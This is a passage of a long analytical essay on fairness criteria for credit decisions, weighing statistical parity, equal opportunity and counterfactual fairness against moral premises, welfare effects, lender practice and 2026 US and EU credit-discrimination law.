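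The measured effect of race also depends on how race is signaled. A name can suggest social class as well as race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found little average difference between Black and white users when names conveyed race, but dialect or an explicit statement of race often produced gaps, sometimes in opposite directions for the same model.

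Changing the neighbourhood in an application can affect a model's decisions much more than changing the applicant's name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small open models, changing the census tract from a mostly white area to a minority one but keeping the finances identical. Three of the models rejected the applications more often with the minority tract, by up to 20.6 percentage points. A tract also indicates property values, so this gap is less clearly an effect of race than a gap between names would be.

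Any such swap tests only the direct path from the changed detail to the decision. It holds the rest of the file fixed, so it is a path-specific test that forbids the direct path and allows all others. *EQUITRIAGE* cites Kusner and colleagues for its method but keeps each patient's medical history the same, whereas under the 2017 definition the history could change if sex had affected it. A lender that scored people only on years of steady work would pass every name swap, even though its applicant with three years would have had eight in group A. A lender that used names to identify members of group B and credited them with the lost years would fail the swap but could still be counterfactually fair.

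## Moral premises that favour one model over another

An auditor can compute most fairness statistics without deciding which of them matters, but choosing one requires beliefs about why two groups differ and what gives a person a claim to a loan or a college place.

### Whether the data reflect merit

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement to two assumptions about measurement. A college may want students with grit, the perseverance to pursue a distant goal, but it can record only their answers to a questionnaire. Friedler and colleagues call the qualities that should determine the decision the "construct space" and the recorded features the "observed space". Nobody can inspect the construct space, so the college must make assumptions about it.

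One assumption is "what you see is what you get". If *d* is the true distance between two people and *d̂* the recorded one, then for every pair

|*d*(*x*, *y*) − *d̂*(*x*, *y*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This supports individual fairness. If a lender never treats two applicants more differently than their recorded distance, two applicants who are truly alike can differ by at most 0.01 in their chance of a loan.

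The rival assumption is "we're all equal". Individuals may differ, but the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, so any larger gap in the records is a distortion. This supports statistical parity, because equal selection rates don't create a difference between groups where none existed. That guarantee applies only to the groups as wholes, so the lender must also trust its scores to rank people correctly within each group. Otherwise, it could satisfy parity while approving the wrong members of both.

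Both assumptions can hold only if the recorded groups are nearly alike. If the true gap and the recording error are each at most 0.01, the Earthmover distance between the recorded groups cannot exceed 0.02. The lender's recorded groups are 0.18 apart, so the lender has to give up at least one assumption.

The choice changes who should get a loan. The lender with money for only 1,000 loans has 300 left after approving everyone who scores 0.9. If the scores are right, the 600 applicants who score 0.6, half of them in each group, have equal claims to the remaining loans and could draw lots for them. Giving all 300 loans to group B, as parity requires, would then wrong the 300 applicants in group A who score 0.6.

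Suppose the groups are really alike, but the records have lowered group B's scores without changing their order. The 300 applicants in group B then each have a 90% chance of repaying, like the top 500 in group A, so making them draw lots against people with a 60% chance wrongs them. Equal selection rates would also raise the lender's expected profit from 710 to 800.

Both assumptions are false if a real gap exists but the records exaggerate it. Friedler and colleagues show that parity then treats the stronger group worse than its merits warrant, while a rule based on recorded similarity does the same to the weaker group. Evidence can narrow the choice between assumptions, such as the research they cite showing that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college entrance exam, work differently for African-American students. But such a flaw shows only that distortion explains some of a gap, while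 "we're all equal" requires it to explain nearly all of the gap.

### Real gaps with unjust causes

Many people hold a third view, that the recorded gap is real but should never have arisen. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, allow for this view by distinguishing the potential people are born with from the abilities they have developed by the time someone assesses them. They use the term life's bias for the effect of unequal schools, family money and connections, which can lead people with the same potential to develop very different abilities. Measurement bias comes later, when a test or a credit file misstates the abilities people now have.

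Friedler and colleagues applied "we're all equal" to both cases because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the moral reasons differ, as the lender example illustrates. If measurement bias explains the gap, equal selection rates correct a mistake and the lender earns more. If life's bias explains it, the scores are accurate, and a lender with enough money to lend to everyone above 0.5 loses at least 60 by adopting parity. The argument for parity then has to be that group B is owed something.

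Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the natural rule of requiring parity exactly when measurement errors or unjust social differences cause the gap, and conclude that the history of a gap cannot settle the matter alone. Lending gives a reason to agree. An applicant may have a 30% chance of repaying only because employers discriminated against them, but a loan they will probably default on is a poor remedy. The employers or the public, rather than the lender, may owe the remedy. Someone who thinks the lender should still refuse to pass the injustice on has a reason to prefer counterfactual fairness, which targets the effects of group membership but not other differences.

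### Three ideas of equal opportunity

Political philosophers have long argued about which advantages people may keep. The applicant from group B in the earlier example has three years of steady work, but would have had eight in group A. Four of the missing years are due to being hired late and one to caring for relatives. The applicant's chance of repaying is 0.3, but would have been 0.8 in group A.

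Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may apply and that the institution judge applicants on their present qualifications. A lender may therefore refuse an applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.3. This principle fits a single cutoff for all groups, calibrated scores, and individual fairness with an unadjusted similarity metric. The lender may not count group membership against anyone, but may still rely on differences in qualifications that result from social inequality.

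Rawls demanded more, holding that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social origins. If diligence in the lender's model stands for talent and willingness, the applicant should have the same chance of a loan as a member of group A with eight years of work. Counterfactual fairness comes close to this, and so does statistical parity when the groups have equal talent and willingness. The technical criterion called equal opportunity does not, despite its name, because it protects only people who would repay, and late hiring has already reduced their number in group B.

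Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they result from brute luck and acceptable when they result from free and informed choices. Binns (2020) explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a model-builder could apply this view by sorting features into those for which people are responsible and those for which they are not. Luck egalitarians disagree about whether natural talent is luck. If it is, then part of a loan applicant's diligence should not count either. A lender who regarded every feature as luck would have nothing left to score and would have to give everyone the same chance.

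The year spent on care is a hard case for this theory. The applicant may have chosen it freely, and the theory would then hold them responsible for any resulting disadvantage. Critics such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson object that people who give up income to help others should not end up much worse off for it.

The economist John Roemer describes such disputes as disagreements about when in life the playing field should be level, after which people are responsible for their own choices. Formal equality requires a level field on the day of the application, while Rawls's principle requires one much earlier. But Rawls was describing the institutions of a whole society, so a lender could accept his principle and still deny that its loan decisions must make up for what schools and employers failed to do.

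### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a way to get from a moral view to a statistic. Let *J* be whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need or effort. Let *U* be the benefit or harm at stake, and *G* a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. A procedure is fair only if

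E[*U* | *J* = *j*, *G* = A] = E[*U* | *J* = *j*, *G* = B], for every value *j*.

People with equal claims must have equal prospects, on average, in both groups, though individuals' outcomes may still differ by luck. If a court acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, it wrongs those it convicts, but it is not unfair in this sense because birth dates have no social significance.

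The formula does not specify *J* or *U*. Different choices lead to different fairness conditions:

| What justifies unequal prospects (*J*) | What people gain or lose (*U*) | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The loan | Selection rates |
| Whether the applicant would repay | The loan | True and false positive rates |
| The applicant's score | The loan | Selection rates at each score, as under a single cutoff |
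| Diligence | The loan | Selection rates at each level of diligence |
| The lender's decision | Whether the applicant repays | Repayment rates among people with the same decision |

Loi and colleagues prove the second and last rows, and the others follow by the same substitution. They illustrate the second with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. If the payment is justified because a child would otherwise drop out, the city should equalise error rates between races. They admit that this has an awkward result if Black children drop out more often, because the white children who receive money will then be less likely, on average, to have needed it than the Black children who do.

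Long used a very similar case, in which a city pays people at risk of rearrest, to argue that equal error rates are absurd. The two sides disagree about *J*, which is what justifies a payment. For Loi and colleagues, it is whether someone later drops out, although nobody knows that when the city decides. For Long, it is the person's risk on the available evidence, and the same formula then recommends a single cutoff. Long's choice is easier to defend to a family at the time, because the city can explain a refusal by the evidence it had.

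Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their case for equal predictive values is weaker. In their example, a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and recommends racing only to those it considers safe. They assume that people told to race have a claim to survive, and that people warned against it do not have a comparable one. The recommendation is *J* and survival is *U*, so drivers with the same recommendation should be equally likely to survive in every group. Loi and colleagues call this moral theory ad hoc but suggest that convincing real cases may exist.

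They also answer Hedden's coin example, in which a fair predictor has unequal error rates in two rooms. They argue that the rooms are not socially salient, so the example cannot show that such gaps are harmless between races. Their premise is that unjustified inequality between salient groups matters in itself, even when group membership did not cause it. They support it with the intuition that courts are unfair if they convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. A reader who objects only because they suspect that courts use worse evidence or a harsher standard for Black men does not need that premise, and might stop objecting if an inquiry ruled both out.

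### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

If beliefs about a gap select the model, individual and group fairness may not be rival ideals at all. Binns argues that both can express the same two principles, treating like cases alike and removing undeserved disadvantage. What people really disagree about is the cause of the gap:

| Belief about the gap | Individual version | Group version |
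|---|---|---|
| Personal choices caused it | Unadjusted similarity metric | Calibration |
| Unjust structures caused it | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

In Binns's lending example, women have a worse repayment record than men, partly because clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines. A bank that attributes the gap to unjust structures can correct women's records before comparing applicants, or it can equalise approval rates. Either way, a man may complain that a less qualified woman got the loan instead of him, and the bank can give the same answer, that her record understates her creditworthiness.

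Binns also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in any deeper sense. A predictive model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so its result for each person is a generalisation from others. Someone who wants each case decided on its own merits should object to both individual and group fairness.

The argument succeeds against papers that treat the conflict as a technical trade-off without examining why the groups differ. But people who agree on the cause still have to choose a model. Suppose the lender decides that unjust structures explain the whole gap of 0.18 between its groups' average scores. Under the individual version, it adds 0.18 to every score in group B, much as a college might add 100 points to a disadvantaged group's test results. Applicants at 0.3 rise only to 0.48, below the cutoff, so the lender still approves 50%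 of group B and 80% of group A. Under the group version, it must make those rates equal. If it does so by raising group B's rate to 80%, it approves 300 more loans than under the individual version, though both versions rest on the same belief.

The lender could choose an adjustment that produces parity, for example by matching people's ranks within their groups. But believing that the gap is unjust is not a reason to prefer matching ranks to a flat bonus, so the lender would need another. The harm may also be uneven. If employers held back only some members of group B, and the records do not show which, any adjustment for the whole group also benefits people who lost nothing. A member of group A with the same record as one of those people can fully accept the lender's account of the gap and still object to the adjustment.

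Another weak point is that Binns counts equal error rates, like statistical parity, as a response to unjust structures. Error rates compare decisions with recorded outcomes, so they are only as reliable as those records. If clerks were quicker to mark women's payments late than men's, a test for equal error rates would treat those biased records as correct.

### Judging decisions by the welfare they produce

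Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees an algorithm expects to add most to profits. The algorithm passes over Lakisha because she is likely to have children, and Jamal because he is likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, since the system maximises profit as intended. Kasy thinks most fairness conditions share this flaw because they excuse any inequality that reflects differences in merit, where merit means usefulness to the decision-maker.

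In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) show that a decision can become fairer by a condition such as predictive parity while making people more unequal. Their first example also works for the lender. If the lender knew only applicants' groups, it would expect to profit from both and would approve everyone. Borrowers would repay 69% of the time in group A and 51% in group B, which violates predictive parity. If the lender could foresee every outcome, it would approve only the 1,200 people who would repay, and predictive parity would hold. But the other 800, who would get loans in the first case, would get none. Kasy and Abebe assume that the treatment always benefits the recipient, which is more plausible for jobs than for loans that end in default.

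Their second example includes the welfare that applicants have before the decision. Half of the applicants for a job belong to a disadvantaged group, and half of each group are productive. Members of the disadvantaged group start with no welfare, the others start with one unit, and a job adds one unit for anyone. If hiring from the disadvantaged group is subsidised, an employer hires all its members and the productive members of the other group. Three-quarters of the applicants then end up with one unit and a quarter with two. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and predictive parity holds, but a quarter of the applicants, all from the disadvantaged group, end up with nothing.

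Kasy and Abebe also estimated the effect of COMPAS scores on time in jail under three scenarios. In one, they lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' by one. In another, they gave the maximum score to everyone who went on to reoffend and the minimum to everyone else.

| Scenario | Reoffended among higher-risk (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of the middle half of all defendants |
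|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves down the table. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality between and within the races grows at each step, but their figures only partly support this. The racial gap roughly doubles between the first two rows, from 12 days to more than 23, and then stays about the same. The large increase in the last row is in the spread among individuals. The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the scores were as good as random.

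The last row shows what a welfare measure can leave out. The measure counts days in jail but not harm to victims, and it doesn't distinguish between jailing people who would reoffend and jailing people who would not. Many people would think there is a good reason for the inequality in the perfect-prediction scenario.

Kasy proposes averaging a function *v*(*Y*) of each person's welfare *Y*, where *v* rises more slowly as people become better off, so that gains to people who have little count for more. Levelling down never improves this measure, but it can improve a measure of inequality alone. For example, a lender that refused everybody would reduce the variation in loans to zero. Kasy acknowledges that the approach leaves large questions open, including whose welfare counts, whether to measure it by rights, resources or achievements, and how much more weight to give the worst-off. These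 choices are at least as contestable as the choice of a similarity metric.

The charge that fairness conditions merely express the profit motive is overstated. Kasy proves that several of them nearly hold when profits are nearly as high as perfect foresight would allow. For the lender, which misjudges 26% of its applicants, the theorem limits the gap in true positive rates to 177 percentage points, but no gap can exceed 100. To guarantee a gap below 5 points, the lender would have to misjudge fewer than 1% of applicants. Equal opportunity and equalized odds constrain profit until prediction is that good, and statistical parity can constrain it even then.

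Welfare is also harder to measure than error rates. The lender would have to know how a loan affects each kind of applicant, and if it uses a strict cutoff, it cannot learn this from the people it always refuses. Another objection is that a person can have a claim that total welfare does not override. If two applicants are equally qualified and a loan would help one slightly more, the other may still think a coin toss fairer.

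A welfare standard raises the question of who sets it. Kasy and Abebe propose inferring from decisions how much the decision-maker values different people's welfare. If a loan costs a public lender 1 and is worth 2 to any applicant, refusing someone makes sense only if the lender values a unit of that person's welfare at less than one half. An auditor could publish such figures for each neighbourhood. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people, because that depends on the organisation using it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system that started from a social goal and was built with a county's human services department to direct rental assistance more effectively.

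A group fairness condition can also be based on utility. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025) let the designer define a function that measures how much each person gains from a decision, then require its average to be nearly equal between groups. Linear programming can find the most accurate rule that meets this condition. In their simulation, two groups have the same incomes and approval rates, but applicants in one ask for loans of about $550,000 and those in the other for about $500,000. Equalized odds leaves a gap of $25,384 between the groups in the average sum lent per applicant. Their method removes the gap and reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point.

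Pichler and colleagues regard the original gap as intuitively unfair. But to lend equal sums per applicant, the bank has to approve the group with larger requests about 9% less often. If members of that group want bigger houses, they can fairly complain about the lower approval rate. If sellers charge them more for the same house, equal sums would leave them with fewer houses. Whether the condition is fair depends on the function, and the right function again depends on why the groups differ.

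### What people judge to be fair

Researchers have also asked the public about these choices. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, separates judgements about who gets what from judgements about the procedure and about whether people receive an explanation. Three early experiments on who gets what reached different results.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which formal condition best matched participants' choices between algorithms that predicted crime or skin cancer. Statistical parity matched best in both settings, even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

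In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena and colleagues asked people how a loan officer should divide money between two applicants with different repayment rates. They tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. This resembles a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equals their score, a rule that satisfies individual fairness.

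In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to each compare two models for granting bail, one of which equalised a property between races that the other left unequal. Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and in every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly favoured the less popular option.

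The experiments differ in their settings, questions and answer options, so they do not show that the public favours one model. Online workers are also a poor substitute for the defendants and borrowers who bear the consequences. When a question omits the cause of a gap between groups, respondents have to guess it, so two people with the same principles can give opposite answers.

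## Which model fits lending

Repayment is easier to record than most prediction targets, because a borrower either pays on time or does not. But a lender learns the outcome only for people who get loans. A loan that ends in default also harms the borrower. Lenders can charge risky applicants more instead of refusing them, so a fairness test that looks only at approvals covers only part of how the lender treats people.

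### Missing outcomes and thin files

A lender can't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can only estimate the true positive rates that equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on. It can check calibration only for scores above its cutoff. Suppose the lender with two groups of applicants expects 30% of the 500 people in group B who score 0.3 to repay, but 50% of them would. Group B's true positive rate would then be 59% instead of 71%, and the lender could not discover this from its own loans.

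A credit bureau, which collects records from many lenders, can supply some of the missing repayment data, because a person refused by one bank may borrow from another. The lender can also approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If its scores are right, lending to 50 of those 500 applicants would cost it 20 in expected profit, or 3% of the total. But about 35 of the 50 would default, and a repayment rate estimated from such a small sample could be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

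Credit files also contain less information about some groups. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because their files record little past borrowing, not because the scoring models fit them poorly. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. Moving a cutoff cannot make scores more precise, because it adds no information about who will repay.

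### What each rule costs on real credit scores

In the 2016 paper that introduced equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850 and belonged to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The researchers counted a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%. The researchers therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers repay, so that a default costs about 4.6 times as much as a repaid loan earns.

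| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Needs the applicant's race? |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% | Yes |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% | No |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | Yes |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% | Yes |

The most profitable rule used a separate cutoff for each race because the same score did not indicate the same risk for every race. Ignoring race cost the lender less than 1% of its profit, while parity cost more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Among people who would not default, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people under the two most profitable rules, and parity reversed this. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default better for the white majority than for any of the minorities.

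These figures are more than twenty years old and do not show what a bank would lose today. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the target partly because it makes the differences between the rules easier to see. The chance of default on a new loan at the same score was only about 2%. Everyone in the data already had a credit score, so the study leaves out the people lenders know least about.

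### When extra loans harm borrowers

Profit figures also leave out what loans do to the people who get them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measured this by the change in a group's average credit score after one round of lending. If *p* is an applicant's chance of repaying, *g* the rise in their credit score after repayment and *h* the fall after default, a loan changes the score on average by

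*gp* − *h*(1 − *p*).

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) simulates lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and refusal of a loan leaves it unchanged. A loan therefore raises the expected score only of people who have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

With those numbers, a loan in the running example raises the credit score of an applicant at 0.9 by an average of 52.5 points. It lowers the score by an average of 15 points for an applicant at 0.6 and 82.5 points for one at 0.3. The table shows the effect on group B as a whole.

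| Rule | B approved | Change in B's average credit score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only those at 0.9 | 20% | +10.5 | 560 |
| One cutoff at 0.5 | 50% | +6.0 | 680 |
| Parity, fewer loans in A | 50% | +6.0 | 620 |
| Parity, more loans in B | 80% | −18.8 | 560 |
| Equal opportunity, fewer loans in A | 50% | +6.0 | 632 |
| Equal opportunity, more loans in B | 85% | −23.1 | 539 |
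| Most profitable individually fair lottery | 61% | −9.2 | 532 |

Levelling up lowers group B's average score because every additional loan goes to someone who will probably default. The lottery also lowers it, but by less, and levelling down leaves it unchanged.

A lender that must satisfy parity or equal opportunity will choose the cheaper way to comply, which depends on the sizes of the groups. If both groups have the same number of applicants, it will refuse more people in group A. Lending more in group B becomes the cheaper way to reach parity when group B has fewer than half as many applicants as group A, and the cheaper way to reach equal opportunity when it has fewer than about a third as many. Between a third and a half, parity lowers group B's average score but equal opportunity does not.

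Liu and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Parity and equal opportunity can each lower a disadvantaged group's average score if the group is small enough. When the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted down, equal opportunity can avoid harm that parity causes. But they also found cases in which only equal opportunity causes harm. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group's reliable members are already more likely to get loans than the other group's.

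On the 2003 scores, parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity had nearly the same effect on their scores as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered the average.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, lending for profit alone never lowers a group's average score. The running example breaks the assumption, because the lender profits from applicants at 0.6 while their credit scores fall. The same can happen with a real lender that charges enough interest, so its profit does not prove that its customers are better off. A credit score is also not the same as welfare. A loan that lowers someone's score by 15 points on average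 may still be worth having if it pays for an operation or a car to get to work.

The harm also depends on the lender's estimates being right. If the applicants at 0.3 in group B really had a 70% chance of repaying, each extra loan would raise their credit scores by 7.5 points on average and earn the lender 0.4. Liu and colleagues show that a bank that underestimates a group's chance of repaying lends it too little, which makes a fairness requirement more likely to help.

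In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine whether fairer lending can reduce the lender's own later losses. They add a second round, in which the same people apply again under the same rule. Lending to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing on average in the first round. If the applicant repays, their score rises and they return as a profitable customer. If they default, their score falls and the bank can refuse them, avoiding further losses.

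Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a bank can do worse in the second round by giving fairness too little weight. The result holds most easily when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, which never requires the bank to lend less to anyone. If fairness means equal rates, the result also requires the bank to gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other. In experiments on the 2003 scores, small fairness weights were again worse than some larger weight for the bank or the disadvantaged group, and better for neither.

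This is a good reason to lend slightly below the break-even point, but not far below it. It also depends on borrowers returning to the same bank, since a rival that wins their next loan would profit from the risk the first bank took. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a bank that judges a model by its accuracy may appear to gain because defaulters' scores have fallen and their next default is easier to predict.

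### Gaps in price

Suppose a default costs the lender 1, and competition forces it to charge just enough to break even on each borrower. For a borrower with score *p*, it must earn (1 − *p*)/*p* if the loan is repaid, which is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.67 at 0.6 and 2.33 at 0.3. At these prices it could approve everyone, so statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would all hold. But the average price would be 0.72 in group A and 1.39 in group B. An auditor who examined only approvals would miss that group B pays nearly twice as much. The gap could be even wider, because a higher price can cause people to default.

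In *Predictably Unequal?*, first circulated in 2017, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used both traditional statistics and machine learning to predict default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer methods. In the researchers' model of the market, machine learning widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups. They attributed most of the change to the new methods' flexibility in fitting patterns of default, and less to any ability to infer borrowers' race from other features.

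Language models raise a different concern. *Hidden in the Reasons* found that some of them reject more mortgage applications from minority areas. But the models it audited were not trained on a lender's repayment records, so its results do not change the earlier findings on interest rates.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict repayment about equally well while approving different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an algorithm with a disparate impact therefore nearly always has a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

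For example, suppose the lender builds a second model that relies less on the length of people's credit history and more on whether they have paid their rent. In this invented case, the results on past applicants might be:

| | Current model, A | Current model, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 500 | 760 | 560 |
| Approved and would repay | 630 | 360 | 600 | 400 |
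| Approved and would default | 170 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 91% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Profit | 460 | 220 | 440 | 240 |

Both models earn 680 in total and make the right decision for 74% of applicants. The alternative reduces the gap in approval rates from 30 percentage points to 20, and the gap in true positive rates from 21 points to 9, without using group membership. Some people in group A lose loans they would have repaid, but the lender had no better reason to choose the model that favoured them.

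Alternative models rarely perform exactly as well as the current one, so lenders need to decide how much performance they will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several thresholds in use. Some lenders accept a model whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the current one's, or within the margin of statistical error. Others accept any model that outperforms an earlier version of their own system.

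For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what US lenders do in practice. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams check whether individual features are proxies, then look for gaps in the results of the riskiest models. Many lenders do not ask customers their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

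Most of those interviewed said their firms searched for alternatives by removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. This method is weak because the remaining features often carry the same information as the one removed. A few firms generated thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest that came within 1% or 2% of the original's performance. This search is more likely to succeed, but with so many candidates, the chosen model's small fairness gap may be partly due to luck, so a lender should test it on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

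Lenders may not use a fairer model even after finding one. The business side usually decides, and several people told Black and colleagues that modelling teams refused almost any loss of performance. One said that modellers judge alternatives by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between true and false positive rates at any cutoff, and might reject models scoring 0.48 and 0.49 if the current one scored 0.50. Yet the same person said that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A loss that firms already tolerate between retrainings is a poor reason to reject a fairer model.

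Legal caution is another obstacle. Many firms withhold data on race from the people who build models because they fear claims of disparate treatment. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis that showed the problem.

One lender used a different test. It compared each racial group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered the model low-risk if the predictions did not widen the gap between groups. Like base rate tracking, this test would pass a model that mixed up the safest and riskiest people within a group.

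### Credit discrimination law at the end of 2026

US federal law now gives lenders less reason to search for less harmful alternatives. Until 21 July 2026, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stated that a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect might be illegal, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. A CFPB rule published on 22 April (91 Fed. Reg. 21,620) replaced that text with a statement that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". "Effects test" is an older name for disparate impact.

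The agency's main reason is the wording of the Act. It decided that following the statute's language mattered more than the interests of people who had relied on the old interpretation. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency also noted that the Supreme Court has not held disparate impact claims to be available under every anti-discrimination law. The change follows an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

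The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congressional reports from the 1970s said that Congress wanted the disparate-impact doctrine from employment law to apply to credit. Regulators under both parties then read the Act that way for about fifty years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

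The dispute is largely about whether the credit statute meets a test from the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, which allows disparate-impact claims when a statute's text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's state of mind. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes. NCLC argues that this language is enough, especially given the history, but the agency disagrees. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether they will accept the agency's reading here.

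Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. In one, the National Fair Housing Alliance argues before a federal court in Washington that the rule contradicts the Act, that the agency failed to analyse the rule's costs properly, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League's suit also challenges a change limiting special purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to extend credit to disadvantaged groups.

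Under that change, commercial lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme. This affects the choice of fairness model because the programmes had been a lawful exception to the ban on considering these attributes, and a lender would need an exception of this kind to set separate cutoffs to achieve parity or equal opportunity.

Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, whether such claims are allowed depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact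 may be illegal there. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has legal reasons to look for alternatives.

It may still search less thoroughly. Before the rule was final, people told Black and colleagues that examinations by federal regulators motivated their work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act does not require equal approval rates or equal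 error rates, so lenders and regulators will still have to decide which gaps between groups count as discrimination.

### Choosing a rule for loans

For most commercial loans, a single cutoff on calibrated scores is the best starting point. Applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision, and a lender can apply the rule without knowing anyone's race. It also limits how many people take on debts they probably cannot repay, if the cutoff is high enough to protect borrowers as well as profits. In the running example, protecting borrowers would mean raising the cutoff from 0.5 or making default less damaging.

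The rule is only as fair as the scores it uses. A lender can use calibrated scores to hide redlining, or never learn which people with little credit history are good risks. It should therefore have to collect reasonably available evidence about the people it refuses, and adopt a less discriminatory model when the loss of performance is negligible. These duties address the causes of many mistaken refusals and help reliable applicants without lending to people who will default.

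Equal opportunity gives the lender a financial reason to do this work, since the lender has to pay for its own poor predictions. Meeting the condition on the 2003 scores cost about 7% of profit, far less than parity did. As a requirement, though, it is poorly targeted, because it can lead the lender to approve hundreds of people scored at 0.3 without knowing which of them are good risks. It works better as a warning, because the lender can use a large gap in estimated true positive rates to see where better data would help most. However, infra-marginality can produce a gap even when the scores are accurate.

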